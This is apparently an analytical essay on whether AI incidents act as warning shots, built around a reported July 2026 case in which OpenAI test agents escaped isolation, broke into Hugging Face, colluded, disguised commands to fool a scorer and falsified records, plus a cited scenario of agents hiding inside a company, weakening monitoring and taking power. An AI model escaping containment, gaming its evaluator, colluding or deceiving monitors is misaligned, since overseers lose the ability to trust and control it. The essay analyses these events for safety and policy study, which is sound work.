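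For attacks on infrastructure, the best evidence comes from cases without AI agents. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression outside the security community. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 was less sophisticated and did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the American Southeast. This suggests that people respond more to disruption of their daily lives than to the sophistication of an attack. An AI-driven attack of this kind would be fairly easy to attribute to AI. But after years of warnings it might not surprise anyone, and the obvious response would be to buy AI for cyber defence. If a hostile country were behind the attack, most of the anger would be directed at that country.

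Backlash is a problem in all of these cases, because a demonstration that AI is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful, and governments tend to want powerful technologies.

### Applying the conditions to the Hugging Face incident

The grades in this table come from applying the eight conditions to what happened in July 2026. The researchers did not assign these grades, because they left autonomous rogue systems for later work.

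| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | Nobody knows how much time remains before AGI |
| Visceral | Uncertain | Nobody was hurt and daily life went on, but 700 cooperating agents make a vivid story |
| Sudden | Uncertain | The attack took days, but the public learned the details over nearly six weeks |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | It probably surprised most of the public, but AI safety researchers had predicted such behaviour |
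| Attribution | Pass | OpenAI confirmed that its models did it |
| Backlash | Uncertain | People can blame OpenAI alone, or want AI tools to defend against AI attackers |
| Response availability | Uncertain | Campaigners already had a pause to propose, but an effective one would need several countries to agree |

The incident meets the attribution criterion only in the sense that people accept AI was involved, and they can accept that while blaming the whole affair on a careless test. Attribution is still much clearer than it would be for a pandemic, because the developer had the agents' logs and admitted responsibility within days. The incident has much less visceral impact than a pandemic would. In that respect it is closer to the Ukrainian power cut than to Colonial Pipeline, since it was technically remarkable but hardly anyone had to change their plans.

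Several grades would differ between audiences. A security engineer at a company that stores its models on Hugging Face might find the break-in visceral, while a retired teacher might never hear of it. The conditions would be more useful if researchers graded each one separately for officials, AI developers and the public.

An event may not need to meet all eight conditions. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists historical events that activists used to argue for regulating a technology, and rates each by the harm it did and its relevance to the activists' concern. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little relevance to genetically modified crops, and mad cow disease killed people but was also largely irrelevant to them. Opposition to genetically modified organisms nevertheless rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national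 bans led to an effective moratorium in the European Union. COVID-19, by contrast, killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but led to no significant change in policy on research with dangerous viruses.

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often warnings work, because AI Impacts chose events that were already well known. It also warns that it did not check all of them thoroughly. Dolly and mad cow disease came so close together that the list can't be used to separate their effects. But the examples suggest that a response can be strong when the harm is small or irrelevant, and weak when the harm is enormous.

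An event could also score high on these conditions even if the public drew the wrong conclusion from it. People only have to believe that AI was responsible, and the backlash condition assumes that restraint is the correct response. The conditions measure how persuasive an event would be to people who want a halt, which has little to do with how much it reveals about AGI.

### Is it worth waiting for an incident?

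Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. He had urged people to use it to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he reports that they achieved almost nothing. He thinks AI will be much harder, because few people have an economic interest in gain-of-function research, while enormous economic interests favour rapid AI development.

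Commenters replied that COVID-19 is just one case and listed others in which governments did act on a threat, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle the former Soviet Union's weapons. One commenter who worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic came away thinking that influencing the government was easy. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

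COVID-19 is also a weak guide to AI warning shots because nobody has established that a laboratory caused it. If attribution matters, an AI incident whose developer admits responsibility should have a better chance of changing policy. On the other hand, the pandemic was extremely visceral, and that was not enough to change policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. Its developers can then say that the real problem was a terrorist, or that a smarter model would have refused to help. They accept that a minor disaster could still lead to a ban on superintelligence. After September 11, American officials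 who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. This is the pattern Kingdon described, in which the solution exists before the event.

#### The case for preparing

People who want to prepare for incidents think partial failures are more likely than the early arguments assumed. Companies now retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its goals in the next round of training might try to keep them, even with poor odds of success. Models are also very good at some tasks and bad at others, and one that overestimated its abilities could fail in public.

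The political argument is that governments are rarely good at acting on predictions, but after an incident, advocates can ask officials to respond to something that has happened. Policies that had seemed too extreme to mention then become open to discussion. If the response could easily be either sensible or foolish, preparation may have a large effect. That preparation could include drafting laws, getting to know the officials who will be in charge, and deciding which incidents should trigger which measures.

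Advocates who expect an opening may also avoid claims that sound excessive now, to preserve their credibility for when it comes. This could be a mistake if no opening comes.

#### The "cavalry" critique

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think their colleagues expect a warning shot to come to their aid and believe they only have to hold out until then. These critics think an incident changes minds only if people already have a way to interpret it.

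They illustrate this with an imaginary disaster in which an AI that controls intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients. The public would hear about one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power failure and another a software update, while a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story. Some of those who still cared might argue about whether the patients should have been on life support at all. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not hear the same warning.

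On this view, an effective incident confirms something people already knew would be alarming, is quick to recognise, and points to an obvious next step. Public education therefore has to come before the incident. A familiar kind of event can still surprise people by its timing, as a burglar alarm does, so this view is compatible with the condition that an event be unexpected.

The weakness of this approach is that people who have learned in advance to see AI incidents as signs of catastrophe may see every incident that way, including those that are the fault of a careless company. Campaigners could reduce this problem by also saying which incidents would not support their view. They seldom do, probably because it would make their message less stirring.

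#### Acting without an incident

A more hopeful argument is that politicians may not need a disaster before they act, because AI threatens them personally. They could wait for an oil spill before regulating tankers because a spill was unlikely to kill them. If they came to believe that a single AI failure could kill them and their families, they might treat that risk as seriously as the threat of war. Supporters of this view point out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

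The nuclear example supports only half of the argument. Governments understood the danger early, but they responded by building thousands of the weapons, and they never agreed on how to disarm. A president who believes AGI could be deadly may conclude the country must build it before its rivals do. The year 2000 bug is a better precedent, since governments and companies spent heavily to prevent a failure that had not happened yet. But it had a fixed date and a known remedy, and no country expected to gain an advantage by leaving its computers unrepaired.

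### Do repeated alarms dull concern?

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that early alarms can make later ones less effective. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and others are right to dismiss it. By the time the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

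Research in other fields gives mixed support to the idea that false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he reported that they showed less fear the second time. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that false alarms had little influence on coastal residents' decisions to evacuate. It studied residents after two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in 1996 and came ashore elsewhere.

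A tornado warning names a place and a time, so people soon know whether it was false. A warning that AGI could cause a catastrophe usually has no deadline, so nobody can show that it was wrong. This may protect the people who give such warnings, but it also prevents them from building a record of being right. Warnings with dates, such as a prediction that AI will escape human control by 2027, should be more vulnerable to the effect that Simmons and Sutter found.

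Many of the events that Yudkowsky and Soares cite were not false alarms. OpenAI's o1 model did deceive the people testing it, although it did no damage. If people stop caring about such cases, it is because they have got used to small failures, which is closer to Gwern's normalisation of deviance than to crying wolf. Campaigners can avoid crying wolf by making fewer and more careful predictions, but they can't stop people from getting used to real incidents by keeping quiet about them.

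The reaction to the Hugging Face incident counts against the strongest version of the Lemoine effect. People had warned for years that AI systems would break out of their test environments, and Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to such warnings in 2025 as "a collective shrug". A year later, an escape that injured nobody led to a state lawsuit and a senator's inquiry. Earlier warnings may still have weakened the reaction, but they did not prevent it.

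## What an incident can and cannot show about future AI

How much people should conclude about AGI from the Hugging Face incident depends on how strongly the behavior of the agents that OpenAI tested in July supports claims about AI systems that do not exist yet.

### Updating a belief after an incident

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is:

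odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control. (All the numbers here are invented.) She thinks an incident like the one in July had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is going to escape, and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the incident doubles her odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%.

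Her colleague also starts at 10%, but he thinks AI companies were almost bound to have an incident like this while they learned how to test agents. He puts the chance of one at 90% if AI is going to escape and 80% if it is not. His likelihood ratio is 1.125, so his estimate rises only to about 11%.

The engineer and her colleague may agree about everything that happened in July, but they disagree about how likely it was in a world where AI stays under control. Going over the details of the attack again may not bring them closer to agreement. It might help more to ask how often other technologies had failures like this before people learned to manage them.

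The starting point matters as well:

| Probability beforehand | Likelihood ratio of 1.125 | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 83% |

The hypothetical programmer who raised his estimated probability of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 5% after reading about the break-in was using a likelihood ratio of about 5. He could defend that only if he thought such incidents would be fairly rare if AI turns out to be safe.

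The more strongly someone expected an incident like this, the less it can raise their estimate of the chance of an escape. Someone who put the chance of such an incident at 90% and the chance of an escape at 10% can raise the second estimate to at most about 11% after learning that the incident happened. The chance of both was at most 10%, and 10% divided by 90% is about 11%.

It is therefore relevant that Ajeya Cotra, the METR investigator who called the incident a major warning shot, had not expected what she found. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had been wrong about, including the number of agents, their aims and their efforts to falsify records of their own work. But surprise alone does not make an incident informative about AI, because an event can be unexpected for reasons unrelated to AI.

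The same incident can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. A single confirmed case refutes the claim that no current AI agent would attack an outside company without instructions to do so, but it is much weaker evidence of how often agents would do it. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 700 or so attackers were at most a few per cent of them. However, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. The lower percentage is more useful for estimating how often agents go wrong, and the higher one for estimating what they do once others have started.

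### Repeated incidents and rising counts

The engineer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several incidents only if each incident is still just as informative once she knows about the others. If that holds and each incident has a ratio of 2, one incident takes her from 10% to 18%, three take her to 47%, and ten take her to 99%.

Incidents of the same kind are usually not independent evidence. Suppose the first one shows that a particular model attacks outside systems when it gets an impossible task. If OpenAI gives the same model more impossible tasks, a second attack is about equally likely whether or not AGI will eventually escape control. The second attack's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the engineer's estimate that AGI will escape control should stay near 18%. Suppose instead that the second incident is slightly different, with an 80% chance of happening if AGI will escape control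 and a 70% chance if it won't. Her estimate should then rise to about 20%.

For the same reason, the 700 attackers are closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. They were copies of two models and read the same messages. But the copies did not all behave the same way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the investigators' summary on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that decided the plan was malicious and refused to take part.

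The engineer would learn far more from an attack by another company's model, with different training and a different task, than from another attack by the July model. Repeated attacks by one model are still useful to its developer, who needs to know how often it misbehaves.

A rising number of reported incidents is also hard to interpret, because the number depends on three things:

reported incidents = incidents that happen × share that someone detects × share that the company discloses

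Suppose AI companies have 100 incidents in each of two years. In the first year they detect 20% of them and disclose a quarter of those, so the public hears of 5. In the second year, after a scandal and a new reporting law, they detect 60% and disclose half of those, so the public hears of 30. The number of publicly known incidents has risen sixfold, although the AI has not become more dangerous.

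The number of reported incidents would rise if companies ran more agents, so a fairer measure is the number of incidents per thousand runs under the same monitoring. Companies could also apply new monitoring methods to records from older models, which would show whether the behaviour is new or whether nobody had looked for it. Without these comparisons, a company that starts reporting incidents honestly will look worse than one that doesn't report them.

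### Shared causes and surface resemblance

Nobody can count past cases of AGI to get a likelihood ratio, so people tend to rely on analogy. They reason that because the July agents resemble the AI they worry about, future AI will do something similar.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed an influential theory of how people draw conclusions like this. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she argues that an analogy carries over the relations between things but not their attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Their differences in size and shape do not weaken the analogy, and it would not be any stronger if both were cylindrical.

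People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, because it helps to explain why the planets orbit the sun. They leave out the fact that the sun is hotter, which has nothing to do with orbits. Gentner calls a match based only on shared attributes "mere appearance". For example, a sunflower's resemblance to the sun does not explain how either of them works.

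The July agents looked a lot like human conspirators. They gave themselves names, pressured one another and wrote excitedly about finding other agents. That resemblance doesn't show that they would also resent being caught. *AI metaphor studies* (2025), an overview of research on how people describe AI, cites work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways of making AI sound human and gives advice on avoiding them.

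Other features of the incident are causal. Agents falsified parts of their records because they expected a check on those records to keep them from getting a passing score. A system with a different goal and a different overseer could have the same reason to interfere with its overseer. A good analogy between the July incident and AGI has to rest on causal relations like this one.

People do not usually think of the cases with the most similar causes. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, had volunteers read a large set of stories and later gave them new ones that resembled the originals in different ways. The new stories mostly reminded people of old ones with similar surface details. But when people rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to another, they relied mainly on shared causal structure.

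*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports a later experiment by Trench and Minervino that used popular films such as *Jurassic Park*. When a new situation also resembled a relevant film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film to argue a point, compared with 30% when it did not. Seven hundred runaway AI agents will probably remind people of films about robot uprisings, whatever caused the attack. A more encouraging finding is that people are fairly good at judging a comparison once someone shows them both cases.

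Structure-mapping describes how people reason, but a well-formed analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. The dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from a stricter test by the philosopher Mary Hesse. In the familiar case, the known similarities must be causally connected to what people want to predict. There must also be "no compelling reasons" to deny such a connection in the unfamiliar case.

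The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* points out that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for arguments by analogy, and that the usual guidelines can conflict. One example is the argument that Mars may support life because, like Earth, it orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has moons. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this suggestive, since it concluded only that there might be life. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about other planets.

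Similarly, an argument from the July incident to AGI is easily strong enough to show that loss of control deserves serious investigation, but it may not support a particular probability, because we know so little about AGI.

### The July incident compared with loss of control of AGI

The table compares the incident with the kind of event that people fear. The column on AGI is speculative.

| | Hugging Face incident | Loss of control of AGI |
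|---|---|---|
| Goal | To pass a test, though some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group | Any goal that developers do not want and that makes lasting access or power useful |
| Capability | Enough to break into one company, but not to carry out several of the agents' other plans | Enough to defeat repeated attempts by companies and governments to regain control |
| Test conditions | Impossible tasks, large budgets and some of the usual safeguards off | Probably ordinary use, with the AI doing important work |
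| Safeguards | Leaky isolation and missed alarms, with little effort by the agents to deceive humans | Perhaps much better, but AI may help to run them and may try to defeat them |
| Reversibility | The attack died down, and people could repair the damage | Permanent, by definition |

The cases differ most in capability and reversibility. According to METR, by 13 July the agents still had not found a way to alter earlier parts of their records, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes ended in conflict. An AI that could take permanent control from people would have to be far more capable than these agents.

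The attack ended without anyone defeating the agents. METR attributes the sharp fall in activity on 12 July partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer, and partly to the end of many runs, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified. The agents existed only for the length of a test, an accidental protection that a company would lose if it let agents run for months.

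The unusual test conditions matter only to the extent that they caused the attack. Impossible tasks probably did contribute to it, but they also occur outside tests. A sales manager could, perhaps unknowingly, give an AI agent a sales target that it has no honest way to reach.

In terms of goals, the agents' willingness to help their "peers" fits loss of control best. METR found that many volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. OpenAI had not asked the agents to help one another, and they sometimes put that help ahead of the task the company had set.

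### Is the resemblance causal?

Cotra makes a strong case that the July incident was more serious than earlier reward hacking. In the typical case published six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, over a thousand agents worked together to undermine the process that judged them, on projects that outlasted individual members. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained commands that the agents had disguised as other commands. They did this to fool an automatic scorer, but human reviewers would have relied on the same records.

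On this view, what caused the behaviour in July would also cause loss of control. Training makes a system pursue a result, and the system works against any oversight that stands in the way. Greater ability makes it more likely to succeed. Cotra thinks another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. In August 2026 she expected leading agents to be capable of this within about six months. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. If the company handed them more and more of its work, and governments came to depend on the same systems, the agents might eventually be able to take power.

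Cotra writes that, compared with those earlier cases, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is hard to evaluate because nobody knows how far away a takeover is or whether progress towards it is steady. Her scenario also requires several things to go wrong in turn, which makes the whole sequence less likely than any one of its steps. If it had five steps, and each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance of happening. The total risk of takeover could be higher, because there may be other routes to it.

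The strongest case that this was an ordinary security failure starts with its mundane causes. Besides the impossible tasks and the missed warnings, OpenAI's isolation had a hole, and the agents first got into Hugging Face with login details they found exposed on the internet, as human attackers often do. Engineers know how to correct each of these mistakes, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the attack. A commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not used machines with no internet connection. If these mistakes caused the attack, its lesson is about careless testing and has little to do with AGI.

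Another commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because a system intensely pursuing a task may communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator just because this helps it finish. This describes the incident well, but it does not weaken the analogy with AGI. People who worry about loss of control mostly expect it to come from systems that pursue a goal too intensely, and few of their arguments require malice.

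The better objection is that people can improve isolation and monitoring, perhaps faster than AI improves at defeating them. Researchers quoted in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, OpenAI could fix every mistake it made in July and still face the same problem with a stronger model. But if better controls are enough, a future AGI might try what the July agents tried and have no chance of succeeding.

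So far, there is fairly good evidence for a causal resemblance in behaviour, meaning that agents will work against a check that keeps them from a reward. The evidence for a resemblance in outcome is much weaker, because permanent loss of control also depends on abilities and circumstances that nobody has observed.

More research could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would want, including the ability to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and find out how often it occurred during training. Researchers could also remove parts of the training data and see what changes. If the attacks disappear without OpenAI's training for cooperation between agents, the cause was probably specific to that model. If models from several companies behave the same way without such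 training, the analogy with future AI becomes much stronger.

Such research would also need more freedom than the first investigators had. A commenter on the LessWrong summary argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster can put the July incident in a reference class, a set of cases that show what usually happens, instead of comparing it with AGI directly. This is difficult because the incident belongs to several classes. As a break-in at a technology company, it is fairly serious, but companies usually recover from break-ins. As a failure during the testing of a new technology, it might even be a sign of progress, since rockets explode on test stands and later ones fly safely. But as a case of reward hacking,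 it belongs to a series of incidents that have quickly become more serious.

Forecasters can easily choose the reference class that gives the answer they already believe. They can reduce this problem by choosing the class before looking at the outcomes and including only cases that share the relevant causes. They can also use several classes and report how far the answers differ. In the Hugging Face case, an insurer predicting next year's break-ins by AI agents should probably give more weight to recent cases involving agents than to the much longer history of break-ins by people.

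None of these classes contains AGI. They can help with predictions about the next few models, where conditions will be fairly similar, but a prediction about AGI also needs a theory of why the pattern should continue.

### Nuclear weapons, reactors and older software

Policymakers used analogies to deal with unfamiliar dangers long before AI. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that American officials deciding whether to send troops to Vietnam in 1965 used historical comparisons to work out what kind of problem they had, how much was at stake and whether force would succeed. The comparison with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, suggested that the United States had to fight, and the comparison with the Korean War suggested that it could succeed if it avoided provoking China. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation recalls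 this debate when discussing metaphors for AI.

Khong found that policymakers often choose an analogy because of "superficial similarities", which fits Gentner's experiments on memory. He also found that policymakers used the same comparisons in private, when they had no public to persuade, which is evidence against the view that they decide first and find an analogy afterwards. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) uses Khong's work to explain why the Obama administration favoured comparisons between Afghanistan and Vietnam.

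Officials have many analogies to choose from. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 that people have used for AI and describes which policy questions each one brings to mind. A comparison with nuclear weapons, for example, draws attention to rivalry between states and the spread of dangerous technology. It is useful for asking whether governments could agree on limits and check that others were keeping to them, but it is little help in judging whether AI will escape control, since warheads do not try to escape. It may also make agreements look easier to verify than they would be, because AI models are far easier to copy than missiles.

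Nuclear accidents are a closer match for some purposes. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Maas lists normal accidents among the concerns that arise when people think of AI as a complex adaptive system. The July incident fits this quite well, since several small mistakes combined to let the agents out. This suggests that more such accidents will happen at companies that have a safeguard for each part of a system but have not tested how the parts interact. The analogy fails at an important point, however, because an AI agent, unlike a reactor, can search for weaknesses in its containment.

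When people think of AI as software, Maas writes, they tend to think of bugs. A bug caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, about 40 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software from the slower Ariane 4, and it could not handle the new rocket's speed. The lesson applies well to AI, since a safeguard that works on weak models may fail on stronger ones. But nobody can trace the July agents' attack on Hugging Face to a line of code, the way investigators traced the Ariane failure to a particular calculation.

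Analogies with computer security can also mislead people about remedies. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software has traditionally helped defenders, who can repair it. Maas notes that publishing AI research may not help in the same way, because some of the weaknesses that AI exploits are in society and are much harder to repair. The difference matters for arguments about open models after an incident like the one in July.

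The best match among Maas's 55 analogies may be AI as an optimisation process. It draws attention to systems that pursue the wrong target, as the agents did when they pursued a passing score instead of the skill the test measures. It also discourages people from assuming that an AI will act as a person would. Few people would find it memorable, probably because it is more a general description than a comparison with a particular event.

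Maas says an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable if the purpose is to start a discussion or draft a law. But people also use analogies to make predictions, and predictions can be wrong. An official who thinks of AI as a weapon, and therefore assumes it will stay where its owners put it, could make a very serious mistake.

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) rejects all of these comparisons as a basis for confident predictions. It argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing, and that people do not understand it well enough to say what it is like. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who relies on a single analogy, including a reassuring one such as the claim that AI is just another tool. The argument therefore justifies more uncertainty about AI, but it does not justify less concern.

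### The absence of disaster so far

People who make the opposite mistake, and treat the lack of a catastrophe as evidence that AI is safe, are partly right. If an incident raises the probability of an escape, the lack of one over the same period must lower it. The engineer who raised her estimate of an escape from 10% to 18% thought there was a 60% chance of an incident by now if AI is going to escape and a 30% chance if it is not. Without an incident, she should have lowered her estimate to about 6%. Someone who would have stayed at 10% is counting only the evidence for an escape.

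The lack of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence than the lack of an incident, because hardly anyone expected the AI systems of 2026 to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of no catastrophe so far was 99% if AI will eventually escape and 100% if it will not. The engineer's colleague, hearing only that civilisation is still intact, should lower his estimate from 10% to 9.9%. The record is even less informative about human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

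A long record of safe use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if something has worked *n* times without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 1,000 safe runs, an agent might still fail 0.3% of the time, which would be 3,000 failures a day for a company that runs it a million times a day. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new model with new tools may need a new record.

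Near misses can encourage the normalisation of deviance that Gwern described. On space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had partly eroded the seals in the booster rockets. NASA noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way through and treated this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the seals should not have eroded at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. An AI company could make the same mistake if it concluded from the July incident that its agents can break into another firm without doing much harm.

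Cotra adds that later groups of agents may be better at hiding what they do, and that companies may cover up what they find, so a year without reported incidents would not be very reassuring. Suppose that only half of all incidents become public, whichever way AI turns out. A reported incident would still raise the engineer's estimate from 10% to 18%, but a year without one would lower it only to about 8%, instead of 6%.

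Treating every year without an incident as proof that AI is hiding something goes too far. Campaigners who believe this should be able to say what would reassure them, such as a year in which independent inspectors had full access to several companies' agents, looked hard for escape attempts, and found none.

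## Experiments on blame and on judging all AI by one system

Psychologists can test whether people treat incidents like the July one as evidence about other AI systems, whether or not it is good evidence. They usually give volunteers a vignette, a short story in which an AI system or a person does something wrong, and then ask questions. The story varies between volunteers in one detail, such as whether the culprit is an AI or a human, so the researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to that detail.

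Experiments on blame are relevant to the claim that the AI caused the event. Spillover occurs when one member's conduct changes how people judge the whole group, and experiments on it are relevant to the claim that other current AI systems would do the same thing.

### An AI that sabotages its colleagues

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's wrongdoing changes people's opinion of other AIs. They ran two experiments on American adults, with 720 and 684 participants. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

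Participants read about an office assistant that does calculations, searches for information and writes summaries. In the immoral version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupts its colleagues' work, and many of them are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software it needs for the job, and nothing goes wrong. Some participants read that the assistant was an AI, and others that it was human.

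They then rated the assistant and the group it belonged to, from 1 to 7, on three measures:

- Negative moral agency: how likely it is to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal against orders.
- Positive moral agency: how likely it is to act morally, for example by saving someone in danger at some risk to itself.
- Moral patiency: how far it deserves moral concern, such as respectful treatment.

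In the first experiment, participants rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. In the second, the assistant was called Ezal, a name that had sounded neither very human nor very machine-like in a pilot study. These participants rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table gives the average ratings for negative moral agency.

| Group that participants rated | After the neutral act | After the sabotage | Change |
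|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

The first experiment found spillover for both groups. The change was larger for chatbots, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07), so this experiment does not show that people generalise more from an AI than from a person.

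In the second experiment, the spillover remained for AIs but not for humans. The rise for AIs in general was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of a short story, and about two-fifths of the rise for Ezal itself. The moral patiency participants attributed to AIs in general also fell, from 4.28 to 3.65, while the small drop for humans was not statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues report the same pattern for positive moral agency, but some of their averages for that measure are inconsistent with one another.

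The researchers call the result a double standard because one AI's act damaged the reputation of all AIs. AIs lost more of their reputation than humans did, but they started with a better one, and even after the sabotage participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. The larger loss may also be a reasonable response to the evidence, since people are familiar with sabotage by employees but not by an AI.

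Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an out-group, a group they don't belong to, and tend to think that members of an out-group are all alike. They did not test this explanation. Between the experiments, they also named the assistant, widened the group and had participants rate both groups. Any of these changes could explain why the spillover to humans disappeared.

A more basic problem is that Ezal is fictional, so its behaviour is not evidence about real AIs. Participants may have answered as though the story were true, or the story may just have brought unpleasant thoughts about AI to mind for a few minutes. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. They also excluded 182 of the 866 people recruited for the second experiment, for incomplete answers or failed attention and comprehension checks. A common mistake was confusing whether the assistant was a human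 or an AI, so the results may describe unusually careful readers.

### Mistakes in public services

Studies of ordinary mistakes give more support to the idea that people generalise more from machines than from humans. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants.

One study used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

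The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative American sample that read about errors in British welfare payments. It was also the same size among people who worked or had trained in technology, who read about false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan. In another study, participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference to the gap. Technical knowledge therefore does not seem to protect people from generalising in this way, though the test did not cover everyday experience with AI products.

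Longoni and colleagues also think the reason is that algorithms seem alike, and unlike Manoli and colleagues, they tested this explanation. Participants rated the algorithms that do this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people who do it (4.46). In a statistical analysis, this perception accounted for about 70% of the gap between predictions for algorithms and for people. However, participants gave these ratings just after predicting another failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction.

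Three conditions weakened the effect or removed it:

- Different suppliers. When participants read that different contractors trained each state's algorithm and that the algorithms had little in common, their rating for the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64. That was not significantly different from the rating for a person.
- Human oversight. When the next algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, the rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm that decided alone.
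- Comfort with technology. The gap appeared reliably only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41.

The result for different suppliers is the most useful of these, because a general dislike of algorithms would have persisted even after participants were told that the suppliers differed. But the text they read more or less told them what to conclude. The public may be harder to convince when an AI company says its models are nothing like a competitor's, and that claim may be less true of companies that train similar models in similar ways.

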